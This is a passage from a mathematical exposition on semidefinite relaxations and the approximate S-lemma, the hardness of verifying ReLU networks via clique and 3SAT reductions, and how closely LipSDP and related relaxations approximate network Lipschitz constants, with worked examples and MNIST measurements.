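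Ben-Tal and colleagues based their approximate S-lemma on this idea. For n variables they proved that p is more than 1/(8n²), which limits the ratio to 2 ln(16n²R), where R is the sum of the ranks of the positive semidefinite matrices. They conjectured that p is always at least 1/4. No larger constant would hold in general, because −(ζ₁ζ₂ + ζ₁ζ₃ + ζ₂ζ₃) equals −3 with probability 1/4, when all three signs agree, and 1 otherwise.

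He and colleagues proved that p is more than 1/87 for any number of variables. A random variable with average 0 can be positive nearly all the time only if its rare negative values are very large. Its average fourth power is then huge compared with the square of its variance. For sums of products of two signs, the average fourth power is at most 39 times the squared variance, so the negative values cannot be that rare. With m positive semidefinite constraints and one indefinite constraint, this gives

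SDP ≤ 2 ln(174mμ) · OPT.

Here μ is the smaller of m and the largest rank of AᵢX among the positive semidefinite constraints. The proof splits each Bᵢ into at most μ terms of the form bbᵀ. The 174 is 2 · 87, where the 2 comes from the tail bound for each term. The indefinite constraint therefore adds 2 ln 87, or about 8.9, to the limit that the same proof gives without it, for any m. If all the other constraints are slabs, μ is 1. For 1,000 variables and 100 slabs, the limit is 19.5, compared with 42.4 from the earlier lemma.

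The approximate S-lemma implies the ordinary, exact one. Suppose that xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x with xᵀPx ≥ 0, and maximize −xᵀQx subject to −xᵀPx ≤ 1 and ε‖x‖² ≤ 1. Only the constraint with P can be indefinite. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that OPT stays bounded as ε shrinks to 0. By their lemma, the optimal multipliers also stay bounded, and in the limit they give λ ≥ 0 for which Q − λP is positive semidefinite. The argument works for any approximation factor that is finite and independent of ε.

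### Three constraints in two variables

With several indefinite constraints, each may hold on a fair share of the draws while no draw satisfies them all. He and colleagues give an example with a large number M:

maximize x₁² + x₂²/M subject to

- x₂² + Mx₁x₂ ≤ 1
- x₂² − Mx₁x₂ ≤ 1
- M(x₁² − x₂²) ≤ 1

The two constraints with products give x₂² + M|x₁x₂| ≤ 1, so x₂² ≤ 1 and |x₁x₂| ≤ 1/M. The constraint on the squares gives x₁² ≤ 1/M + x₂². Multiplying this by x₁² leads to

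x₁⁴ ≤ x₁²/M + x₁²x₂² ≤ x₁²/M + 1/M².

Substituting s = Mx₁² gives s² ≤ s + 1, so s is at most (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The term x₂²/M adds at most 1/M, so OPT is at most 2.618/M.

The identity matrix satisfies all three constraints of the relaxation, because X₁₂ = 0 and X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 1. Its value is 1 + 1/M. Raising X₁₁ to 1 + 1/M gives the maximum, SDP = 1 + 2/M. The ratio is at least 0.38M, and it is larger when computed with the exact optimum.

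| M | Proved limit on OPT, 2.618/M | OPT | SDP | SDP/OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.1624 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 0.0262 | 0.01619 | 1.02 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.00262 | 0.001618 | 1.002 | 619 |

Rounding the identity matrix with random signs gives x₁x₂ = 1 or x₁x₂ = −1, each with probability 1/2. In either case, one of the two product constraints holds and the other fails by M, so the rounded point is never feasible. In the limit of large M, the constraints require x₁x₂ = 0 and x₁² ≤ x₂², so x₁ must be 0. But the identity matrix satisfies the relaxed versions of both conditions with X₁₁ = 1.

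Under the usual regularity conditions, this can happen with three constraints but not with fewer, because, as He and colleagues note, the relaxation is exact with one or two homogeneous constraints. Without those conditions, two constraints are enough. For example, if x₁x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁² − x₂² ≤ 1, the largest value of x₁² + x₁x₂ is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. But every positive multiple of the identity matrix satisfies the relaxed constraints, so SDP is infinite.

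### Minimization, and a limit that depends on the data

For minimization with m constraints of the form xᵀAᵢx ≥ 1, the ratio OPT/SDP can grow as m² even when all the matrices are positive semidefinite. Simai He and colleagues proved that allowing one indefinite constraint doesn't change this order of growth, provided the objective is positive semidefinite. Their upper bound on the ratio is 10⁶m²/π, compared with 27m²/π when every constraint matrix is positive semidefinite. With 100 constraints, the new bound exceeds three billion, so the theorem limits how fast the ratio grows but is too loose to be useful as a numerical guarantee.

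With more indefinite constraints the ratio can be infinite here too. Their example is to minimize x₄² subject to

- x₃² + x₄² + x₁x₂ ≥ 1 and x₃² + x₄² − x₁x₂ ≥ 1
- x₁²/2 − x₃² ≥ 1 and x₂²/2 − x₃² ≥ 1

The first line gives |x₁x₂| ≤ x₃² + x₄² − 1, and the second gives |x₁x₂| ≥ 2x₃² + 2. Together they require x₄² ≥ x₃² + 3, so OPT is at least 3. The diagonal matrix with entries 4, 4, 1 and 0 satisfies the relaxed constraints with objective value 0.

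For maximization, He and colleagues also derived a limit that a computer can evaluate after solving the relaxation. For each indefinite constraint, let sᵢ be the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of AᵢX. This measures how widely xᵀAᵢx varies when x is a Gaussian vector with covariance X. A positive semidefinite constraint always has sᵢ ≤ 1, but in an indefinite one large eigenvalues can cancel in the trace and still make sᵢ large. With d positive semidefinite constraints and q indefinite ones, SDP/OPT is at most 1 plus the larger of these two numbers:

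- 20 + 8 ln d
- the smaller of (20 + 8 ln q) · max sᵢ and √(200 · Σ sᵢ²)

If d is 0, only the second number matters. In the three-constraint example with M = 100, the limit is about 2,460, while the true ratio is 63. Both grow in proportion to M, so the limit cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for this family.

### The eigenvalues of a ReLU equation

The equation for a ReLU neuron is z² − z·wᵀx = 0, if the constant 1 counts as one of the coordinates of x and the bias as the corresponding entry of w. Its matrix has a 1 for z², −wⱼ/2 for each product zxⱼ, and zeros elsewhere. Vectors with z = 0 and x perpendicular to w have eigenvalue 0. The remaining eigenvectors have the form z = 1, x = βw, and they must satisfy

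1 − β‖w‖²/2 = λ and −1/2 = λβ.

Eliminating β gives λ² − λ − ‖w‖²/4 = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 + ‖w‖²))/2.

One eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative unless w = 0. For the weights (1, 1) without a bias, they are 1.37 and −0.37, and for a weight vector of length 10 they are 5.5 and −4.5.

The equation counts as two inequalities, with the matrices A and −A, and both are indefinite. The linear conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ wᵀx also become indefinite when we multiply them by the constant coordinate to make them homogeneous. Each neuron therefore has four indefinite inequalities, so a network with 3,000 hidden neurons has 12,000, while the approximate S-lemma allows only one. The logarithmic formula therefore does not bound the ratio for a network with 10,000 constraints, even though substituting m = 10,000 gives 25.5.

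The limit computed from the data does not help either. It requires constraints of the form xᵀAx ≤ 1, because the proof makes a rounded vector feasible by shrinking it. Shrinking cannot make a vector satisfy z² − z·wᵀx = 0, because it multiplies both terms by the same factor, so a nonzero sum stays nonzero. Writing xᵀAx ≤ 0 as κxᵀAx ≤ 1 for ever larger κ also fails, because sᵢ grows in proportion to κ and the limit becomes infinite.

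### What the missing theorem leaves open

None of this proves that the relaxation of a network is loose, because a theorem's conclusion can hold even when its hypothesis fails. Maximum cut, for instance, keeps its ratio of 1.138 under the indefinite equations xᵢxⱼ = ±1.

He et al. also tested random maximization problems with ten variables and 5 to 100 constraints, using 1,000 problems for each setting. They divided the SDP value by the best value among 100 rounded vectors, so each result is at least the true ratio. The results were close to 1 with one indefinite constraint and somewhat larger when a tenth of the constraints were indefinite.

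The two-neuron network solved by hand earlier shows that the ratio for networks can be arbitrarily large. It has OPT = 2 and SDP ≈ 2.414. Adding an output bias of −1.99 changes these to 0.01 and 0.424, a ratio of about 42. With a bias of −1.999 the ratio is about 415, and with −2 it is infinite. The difference between SDP and OPT stays at about 0.414 throughout. Negative weights had the same effect in maximum cut, where shifting the objective restored the ratio. A network certificate does not allow such a shift, because it depends on whether the bound is above or below zero.

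So the standard relaxation has no finite ratio even for two neurons. But this example concerns only one relaxation, and a computer can solve such a small network exactly by trying all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. Adding constraints to the relaxation might still give a finite ratio for all networks.

### A clique hidden in a network

Unless P = NP, no efficient relaxation has a finite ratio for all networks, because approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer and shows how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs. It credits the NP-hardness itself to an earlier paper, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Martin Skutella, 2024).

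The proof starts from a graph whose vertices are each given one of k colors. A multicolored clique is a set of k vertices, one of each color, with an edge between every two of them. Deciding whether the graph contains one is NP-hard. The proof turns the graph into a network with k inputs, where the value of input x_c selects a vertex of color c.

Each vertex first receives a positive integer, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. For every vertex v with number ω, three neurons form a spike in the input for its color:

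max(0, 8(x − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω) − 1).

This expression is 1 at x = ω and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8, where it stays. For each color, the sum of the spikes is positive only if the input is close to the number of some vertex. For each pair of colors, the network also has spikes in the sum of the two inputs, one for every edge between vertices of those colors. Each of these spikes is centered at the sum of the two vertices' numbers and reaches 0 at a distance of 1/4.

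The output is the sum of T terms, k for the colors and k(k − 1)/2 for the pairs, each between 0 and 1. If the graph has a multicolored clique, using its vertices' numbers as the input makes every term 1, so the output is T. Conversely, suppose that all terms are positive at some input. Each coordinate is then within 1/8 of the number of one vertex, so the sum of any two coordinates is within 1/4 of the sum of their vertices' numbers. All these sums are different integers, so a pair's term can be positive only if the graph has an edge between exactly those two vertices. The selected vertices therefore form a multicolored clique. If the graph has no such clique, at least one term is 0 at every input, and the output never exceeds T − 1.

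A triangle with one vertex of each color shows how this works. We can number its vertices 1, 2 and 4, which have pairwise sums 3, 5 and 6. At the input (1, 2, 4), all six terms are 1. If we delete the edge between vertices 1 and 2, the spike at 3 disappears and the maximum drops to 5.

An output bias of −(T − 1) turns the two cases into a maximum of 1 and a maximum of at most 0. The second maximum becomes exactly 0 if we add k new vertices to the graph, one of each color, with all the edges between them except one. These vertices do not create a clique, but their numbers give an output of T − 1 before the bias. The network has three hidden neurons for each vertex and each edge. The relevant inputs lie in a box whose side is at most about the cube of the number of vertices, and we can rescale the weights to make the box any other size.

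### The consequence for relaxations

Suppose some relaxation gives an upper bound U on the maximum of every network, computable in polynomial time, and U is at most ρ times OPT whenever OPT is positive. If we add 1/ρ to the output of the clique network, then OPT is 1/ρ when the graph has no clique, so U is at most 1. When the graph has a clique, OPT is 1 + 1/ρ, so U is greater than 1. Computing U would therefore reveal whether the graph has a clique, and P would equal NP.

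ρ may even grow with the network, because for ρ = 2ⁿ, where n is the number of hidden neurons, the bias 1/ρ still takes only about n binary digits to write down. The argument also doesn't depend on how the relaxation works. It covers linear relaxations and semidefinite ones with redundant constraints for every pair or triple of neurons, as long as their size stays polynomial and a solver can compute their values accurately enough. It does not cover methods that may take exponential time, such as splitting the problem into cases until the bound is good enough.

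The relaxation gap cannot always be small either. Without the added 1/ρ, OPT is 0 or 1. If U were below 1 for every network without a clique, it would again decide the question. So for every efficient relaxation there are networks with a maximum of 0 for which the bound is at least 1. These networks are safe, but the relaxation cannot certify them. (Multiplying the output weights by 100 raises the gap to 100, so its absolute size depends on the scale of the output.)

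Adding a second hidden layer with a single neuron shows that the result does not come entirely from the output bias. The neuron replaces the output g with max(0, g), which is 0 for every input if there is no clique and ranges from 0 to 1 if there is one. The minimum of this new output is 0 in both cases, and approximating its maximum within any factor is just as hard.

Some hardness remains even with one hidden layer and no biases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph is a ReLU network with two neurons per edge. Its minimum is 0, and its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the size of the largest cut. One of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 shows, without relying on the Unique Games Conjecture, that approximating maximum cut within any fixed factor better than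 Goemans and Williamson's 1.138 is NP-hard. Therefore, no efficient relaxation can have a ratio below 1.138 on these networks unless P = NP.

### Few inputs, or few neurons per layer

Exact maximization is feasible when the number of inputs is small. A hidden layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ regions, and the output of a network with one such layer is linear on each. A computer can solve a linear program in each region. With 3,000 neurons and two inputs, there are at most about 4.5 million regions. With the same number of neurons and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, the maximum number of regions has more than 700 digits.

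Froese and colleagues show that this method is close to the best possible. Their clique network has only as many inputs as the clique has vertices, so a much faster algorithm for networks would give a much faster algorithm for finding cliques. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3SAT takes exponential time, the exponent must grow in proportion to d. This also holds for approximation within any factor.

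Approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verifying such networks is NP-complete even with only four neurons per layer. The input encodes the values of all the variables in a 3SAT formula as base-4 digits, each either 1 or 3, and the layers extract them one at a time. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the cases of two and three are open. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest output of these networks within a certain constant additive error.

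### True Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a ReLU network, it equals the largest gradient norm on any region. An upper bound on the constant limits how much an input change of a given size can change the output. Computing the constant, like maximizing the output, is hard for the clique networks.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers within any finite factor is NP-hard, as the network max(0, g) from above shows. If there is no clique, its output is always 0, and so is its Lipschitz constant. If there is one, the output rises from 0 to 1 somewhere, so the constant is positive. An estimate correct within any finite factor would therefore show whether a clique exists.

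For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues prove only that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. They add an input y and shift every original input by Ty. On the rising side of its spike, a color's term has slope 8 and grows by 8T per unit of y. A pair's term has slope 4 but depends on two shifted inputs, so it also grows by 8T. If there is a clique, all T terms can rise together, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T². Otherwise one term is always missing, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For three colors, T is 6 and the two values are 288 and 280. Their ratio tends to 1 as T grows, so this construction does not rule out a good approximation. The formal Lipschitz constant for one hidden layer, which assumes that every pattern of active neurons can occur, has a relaxation with a constant ratio.

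Networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative are easier. Their output is a convex function of the input, and a short list of linear inequalities describes the set of their gradients. Froese and colleagues use this to compute the Lipschitz constant in polynomial time when input changes are measured by the sum of their absolute entries. When changes are measured by their largest absolute entry, as in most work on altered images, the method needs 2ᵈ linear programs for d inputs.

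### Random noise in the weights

The clique networks look fragile. Their spikes must sit at exact integers, and the difference between T and T − 1 stays 1 however large the network is. Small random errors in thousands of weights could add up to more than 1 and erase that difference. If all hard networks were like this, a little noise in the weights might make verification easy.

Soltanalian shows that adding slight random noise to a network's weights and biases does not make exact verification efficient. In this model, an adversary chooses a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. If a verifier were always correct and its expected running time over the noise were polynomial for every original network, then every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized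 algorithm (NP ⊆ BPP), which most researchers consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

The proof uses 3SAT formulas, in which each clause asks for at least one of three conditions on yes-or-no variables to hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four neurons for each clause. Three of them each contribute 1/3 if one of the conditions holds. The fourth subtracts the surplus, so a satisfied clause counts 1/3 in total and a violated one counts 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 give no advantage, because rounding each one to the nearer endpoint never lowers the output. For m clauses the maximum is therefore exactly

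(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from formulas with u ≥ m/10. The maximum is m/3 for the former and at most 3m/10 for the latter, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.0167m, on each side. Summed over all the weights, the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average, little more than half the margin. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

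Soltanalian also measured how much noise a simple bound on the noise's total effect can tolerate. For networks made of independent blocks that all contribute to the margin, the tolerable noise was about 0.0011 with either 1 block or 128. When only one block contributed, it fell from 0.0012 with 1 block to 0.0000085 with 128.

The theorem is about exact verifiers, but its proof also limits relaxations. If an efficient relaxation certified the noisy network at least three times out of four whenever the original formula had u ≥ m/10, it would distinguish the two kinds of formula with high probability. So unless NP ⊆ BPP, every efficient relaxation fails to certify more than a quarter of the noisy versions of some original networks, even though over 99.9 percent of these versions are safe. An adversary chooses these networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are hard to verify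 after perturbation.

Noise that is drawn once and then known to the verifier is also different from uncertainty about the weights. Analog hardware stores each weight only to within some tolerance, so a certificate for a network on that hardware must hold for every combination of weights in that range. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that current exact verifiers, which treat the weights as constants, cannot handle this problem.

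## Lipschitz bounds with one hidden layer: where a constant ratio holds

A bound on how fast a network's output changes with its input can also provide a certificate. If the right class's score exceeds the wrong class's by more than any allowed change to the input could erase, the network's answer stays the same. Such a bound depends on the network's gradients, so it is unaffected by the output bias that made the ratio infinite in the two-neuron example.

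A network with one hidden layer of n neurons computes

f(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + uₙ max(0, wₙᵀx + bₙ) + c.

An active neuron adds uᵢwᵢ to the gradient, and an inactive one adds nothing. Let A be the matrix with columns uᵢwᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The gradient is then Ay. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of Ay over the patterns y that some input produces. The formal Lipschitz constant allows every pattern:

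formal constant = max ‖Ay‖ over y ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ.

This maximum is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, and it does not depend on the biases bᵢ. Allowing each yᵢ to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 does not change it, because a norm is convex.

The norm used to measure the gradient depends on how the input may be altered. If each pixel may change by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit), a given gradient allows the output to change by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries (its ℓ1 norm). If the Euclidean length of the alteration (its ℓ2 norm) is limited to ε instead, the bound is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

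The definition also covers other activation functions whose slope lies between 0 and some number β, if we multiply A by β. For the sigmoid, β is 1/4. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that an earlier paper used 1, which makes the bound four times too large.

### From patterns to signs

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, reduced the formal constant to the problems of Nesterov and Grothendieck. Those problems use signs instead of zeros and ones, so let yᵢ = (1 + tᵢ)/2 with tᵢ = ±1. If a₀ is the sum of the columns of A, then

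Ay = ½(At + a₀).

Multiplying the fixed vector a₀ by a sign τ turns this into a problem over signs alone and doesn't change the maximum. If τ = −1, flipping τ and every tᵢ negates the whole vector and leaves its norm unchanged. Let B be the matrix A with a₀ added as a column. The formal constant is half the largest value of ‖Bt‖ over all vectors t of n + 1 signs.

For ℓ2 alterations, ‖Bt‖² = tᵀBᵀBt is a positive semidefinite form. By Nesterov's theorem, the relaxation overestimates the form's maximum by a factor of at most π/2. Taking square roots gives a ratio of at most √(π/2), or about 1.253, for the formal constant.

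For ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 norm of Bt is the largest value of sᵀBt over sign vectors s. Each term of sᵀBt multiplies an entry of s by an entry of t, so by Grothendieck's inequality the ratio is at most K_G. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.783 on K_G.

The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector, and its only constraints are that these vectors have length 1. For the network with 784 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons, the ℓ∞ version has 3,785 vectors and as many constraints, but the ratio does not depend on how many there are.

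The two-neuron network solved earlier shows the effect of removing the output bias. Its matrix A has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its formal constant for ℓ∞ alterations is 2. The relaxation maximizes

½(‖t₁ + t₂ + 2τ‖ + ‖t₁ − t₂‖)

over unit vectors. The best choice places t₁ and t₂ at 45 degrees on either side of τ, which gives 1 + √2, the same value as the relaxation of the output. The ratio is again 1.207, but now it stays the same whatever the output bias is. For ℓ2 alterations the relaxation is exact on this network.

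For ℓ2 alterations, no efficient method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. Jop Briët, Oded Regev and Rishi Saket proved that, for a general matrix C, it is NP-hard to approximate the largest ‖Ct‖₂ over sign vectors t within a factor below √(π/2). For the ℓ1 norm, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved the same for factors below K_G, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Both hardness results carry over to networks because, if C has columns cᵢ, the function Σ|cᵢᵀx| is a network with two neurons per column, and its formal constant is exactly the largest ‖Ct‖.

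### The same relaxation as a heuristic

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used the ℓ∞ relaxation to certify MNIST classifiers with 500 hidden neurons, four years before the relaxation's ratio was proved. The relaxation depends only on the weights, so they solved it once for each of the 45 pairs of digits, at about ten minutes per pair, and used the results for every image.

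They also trained a network to keep the bound small, adjusting the dual problem's multipliers along with the weights. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, a gradient-based attack caused errors on about 15 percent of the test images, and the relaxation proved that no attack could cause errors on more than 35 percent. On a network trained to keep a linear-programming bound small instead, the attack caused errors on 22 percent. For that network, the linear program gave an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate, while the semidefinite relaxation gave 93 percent.

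A constant ratio does not prevent such a failure, because it compares the relaxation only with the formal constant, which is the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns. The gradients near a particular image can be much smaller.

### LipSDP is the dual

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, approached the ℓ2 problem through the S-procedure. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the change Δzᵢ in a neuron's output lies between 0 and wᵢᵀΔx, which means that

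Δzᵢ(wᵢᵀΔx − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

Their method, LipSDP, searches for the smallest ρ for which some multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, one per neuron, make

ρ‖Δx‖² − (Σ uᵢΔzᵢ)² − 2Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(wᵢᵀΔx − Δzᵢ)

nonnegative for all Δx and Δz. The output then changes by at most √ρ · ‖Δx‖. Each constraint contains the same indefinite form as a ReLU equation without its bias. A network with 3,000 neurons has 3,000 such constraints, while the approximate S-lemma allows one.

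LipSDP nevertheless has a ratio of at most √(π/2), because Wang and colleagues showed that it is the dual of the relaxation over signs. A direct calculation confirms this. For fixed Δz, the expression above is smallest at Δx = (1/ρ)Σ λᵢΔzᵢwᵢ. Insert this value, write Δzᵢ = uᵢyᵢ/λᵢ and νᵢ = 2ρuᵢ²/λᵢ, and multiply by ρ. The condition becomes

Σ νᵢyᵢ² − (Σ νᵢyᵢ)²/(4ρ) − ‖Ay‖² ≥ 0 for all y.

Now apply the S-procedure directly to the formal constant. The inequalities yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ describe the cube of vectors with entries between 0 and 1. To prove ‖Ay‖² ≤ ρ on this cube with multipliers νᵢ, one needs

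ρc² − cΣ νᵢyᵢ + Σ νᵢyᵢ² − ‖Ay‖² ≥ 0 for all y and c,

where c takes the place of the constant 1. The left side is smallest at c = Σ νᵢyᵢ/(2ρ), and inserting this value gives the same condition as before. The two methods therefore find the same ρ. Going from zeros and ones to signs is only a change of variables, so it doesn't affect the value either.

A constant ratio still holds because we can eliminate the variables that make the constraints indefinite. If we write Δzᵢ = yᵢwᵢᵀΔx with yᵢ between 0 and 1, the output changes by (Ay)ᵀΔx. Among all Δx of length 1, the one pointing along Ay changes the output most, by ‖Ay‖. The problem is then to maximize ‖Ay‖², a positive semidefinite objective, over a cube, where each constraint involves a single variable. The same elimination does not work for bounding the network's output, because the input determines which neurons are active. The formal Lipschitz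 constant omits this dependence by allowing every activation pattern.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a variant meant to be more accurate, with a multiplier for every pair of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that this variant is wrong, because it can return arbitrarily small values for a network that imitates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

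The error is applying the slope condition to differences between neurons. Suppose one neuron's weighted sum rises from −2 to 0, so its output stays at 0, while another neuron's weighted sum and output both rise from 0 to 1. The first weighted sum rises by 1 more than the second, but the first output rises by 1 less, so the slope between the two differences is −1. The pairwise constraints mentioned earlier for network outputs are valid because they compare two neurons at the same input. From here on, LipSDP means the version with one multiplier per neuron.

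### Measurements on MNIST

Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 neurons on MNIST, all with test accuracy above 92 percent, and estimated the formal constant of the output for the digit 8. For the two smallest networks, they also computed it exactly by trying every pattern, up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536. For all the networks, they recorded the largest gradient norm over 200,000 random inputs.

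| Hidden neurons | ℓ∞: relaxation | ℓ∞: exact | ℓ∞: sampled | ℓ2: relaxation | ℓ2: exact | ℓ2: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 |
| 64 | 287.60 | – | 253.89 | 12.573 | – | 11.901 |
| 128 | 346.27 | – | 266.22 | 15.205 | – | 13.030 |
| 256 | 425.04 | – | 306.98 | 18.590 | – | 14.610 |

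With 16 neurons, the ℓ∞ relaxation is 5.7 percent above the exact formal constant, far below the 78 percent the theorem allows. The ℓ2 relaxation is almost exact.

A sampled value is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant and therefore on the formal one. With 256 neurons, both constants for ℓ∞ alterations lie between 306.98 and 425.04, so the relaxation is at most about 38 percent too high. The sample is not enough to determine how much of this difference comes from the relaxation, from activation patterns that no input produces, or from gradients that the random inputs missed. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ patterns, so 200,000 inputs reach very few of them. With 16 neurons, the largest sampled ℓ∞ value equals the exact formal constant, so the true constant does too.

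For ℓ2 alterations and 256 neurons, the relaxation gives 18.590, which is 1.272 times the length of the largest of 200,000 sampled gradients, 14.61. By the theorem, the relaxation is at most 1.2533 times the formal constant. The formal constant is therefore at least 18.590/1.2533, or about 14.83, which is a better lower bound than the sampled one.

For ℓ∞ alterations and 256 neurons, two other methods gave much looser bounds: 1,011.65 from a linear-programming method and 2,697.38 from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. LipSDP agreed with the ℓ2 relaxation to three decimals on all five networks, as duality implies, but took 758 seconds on the largest network, compared with 4 for the relaxation.

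### Formal and true constants

The formal constant itself can be much larger than the true one. For example, suppose a network has a single input and 2k neurons with input weight 1, where half have output weight 1 and half have output weight −1. If all biases are 0, the two halves cancel and the output never changes, so the true constant is 0. If the neurons with output weight −1 have bias −1 instead, only the other half is active for inputs between 0 and 1, so the output rises there with slope k and the true constant is k. The formal constant is k in both cases because it doesn't depend on the biases.

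Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that such constructions exist for both ReLU and tanh networks. They conclude that bounds from methods that ignore biases can be loose by a factor proportional to the width at every layer, so the total looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that the true and formal Lipschitz constants are equal for ℓ2 alterations and sums of ReLU neurons without biases, which are convex functions. If all output weights are nonnegative, maximizing each neuron's term separately gives f(x) = max (Ay)ᵀx over y in the cube. Let z be the longest vector of the form Ay for y in the cube, so that ‖z‖ is the formal constant. Since f(0) = 0 and f(z) ≥ ‖z‖², the output rises with slope at least ‖z‖ somewhere between 0 and z.

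The same argument works for ℓ∞ alterations. Biases don't affect it, because far from the origin they hardly change the average slope. The ratios 1.253 and 1.78 therefore also hold for the true Lipschitz constant of every network with one hidden layer and nonnegative output weights. The hardness results carry over too, since the network Σ|cᵢᵀx| belongs to this class.

Aiming at the true constant of a general network requires constraints that connect each neuron's slope to the input. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, describe the slope v exactly by

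v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − ½)(wᵀx + b) ≥ 0.

On a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, a semidefinite relaxation with these constraints gave an upper bound of 2.68, against a sampled lower bound of 1.86. A linear-programming method that allowed any slope between 0 and 1 gave 4.68. The exact constraints couple the neurons to the inputs again, so the argument for a constant ratio no longer applies.

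### Other norms and deeper networks

Wang and colleagues note that the formal constant can be much harder to approximate for ℓₚ alterations with p below 2. The gradient is then measured in the ℓ_q norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is above 2. When q is finite, maximizing such a norm over signs is hard to approximate even within almost polynomial factors.

At p = 1 the problem is easy again, because the norm is the largest absolute entry of Ay, and maximizing it only requires adding up either the positive or the negative entries in each row of A. The problem is also easier with few inputs. For norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) lists algorithms that achieve any fixed accuracy in time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed.

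With a second hidden layer, each entry of the gradient contains products of two slopes, one from each layer. The ℓ1 norm adds a sign to each product, so the objective has degree three, and neither Nesterov's theorem nor Grothendieck's inequality applies. LipSDP still gives a valid ℓ2 bound when it includes the slope constraints of every layer. Wang and colleagues extended their ℓ∞ dual in the same way but left open whether it has a ratio that holds for all networks. They tested this extension on networks with 64 neurons in each hidden layer.

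| Layers | ℓ∞ bound | Sampled lower bound | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 529.42 | 311.88 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 5,156.5 | 1,168.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 | 7.4 |

For the network with eight layers, the product of the weight matrices' norms was about 82 million, so the semidefinite bound is a large improvement. The factor of 7.4 may be due to the relaxation, the formal constant or the sampling, and no theorem limits any of the three. The formal constant can far exceed the true one even in a tiny network. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, the output max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x)) is always 0, but its formal constant is a million.

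*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but reports severe computational difficulties on deep and wide networks.

Part of LipSDP's advantage over simpler bounds comes from scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the bound given by the product of the matrix norms. Kuang and colleagues reproduced a three-layer MNIST network of width 100 for which this bound was 26.78. Choosing the best scaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A layer-by-layer version of LipSDP gave a bound of 17.88 in almost five minutes, so scaling alone gave more than half of the improvement.

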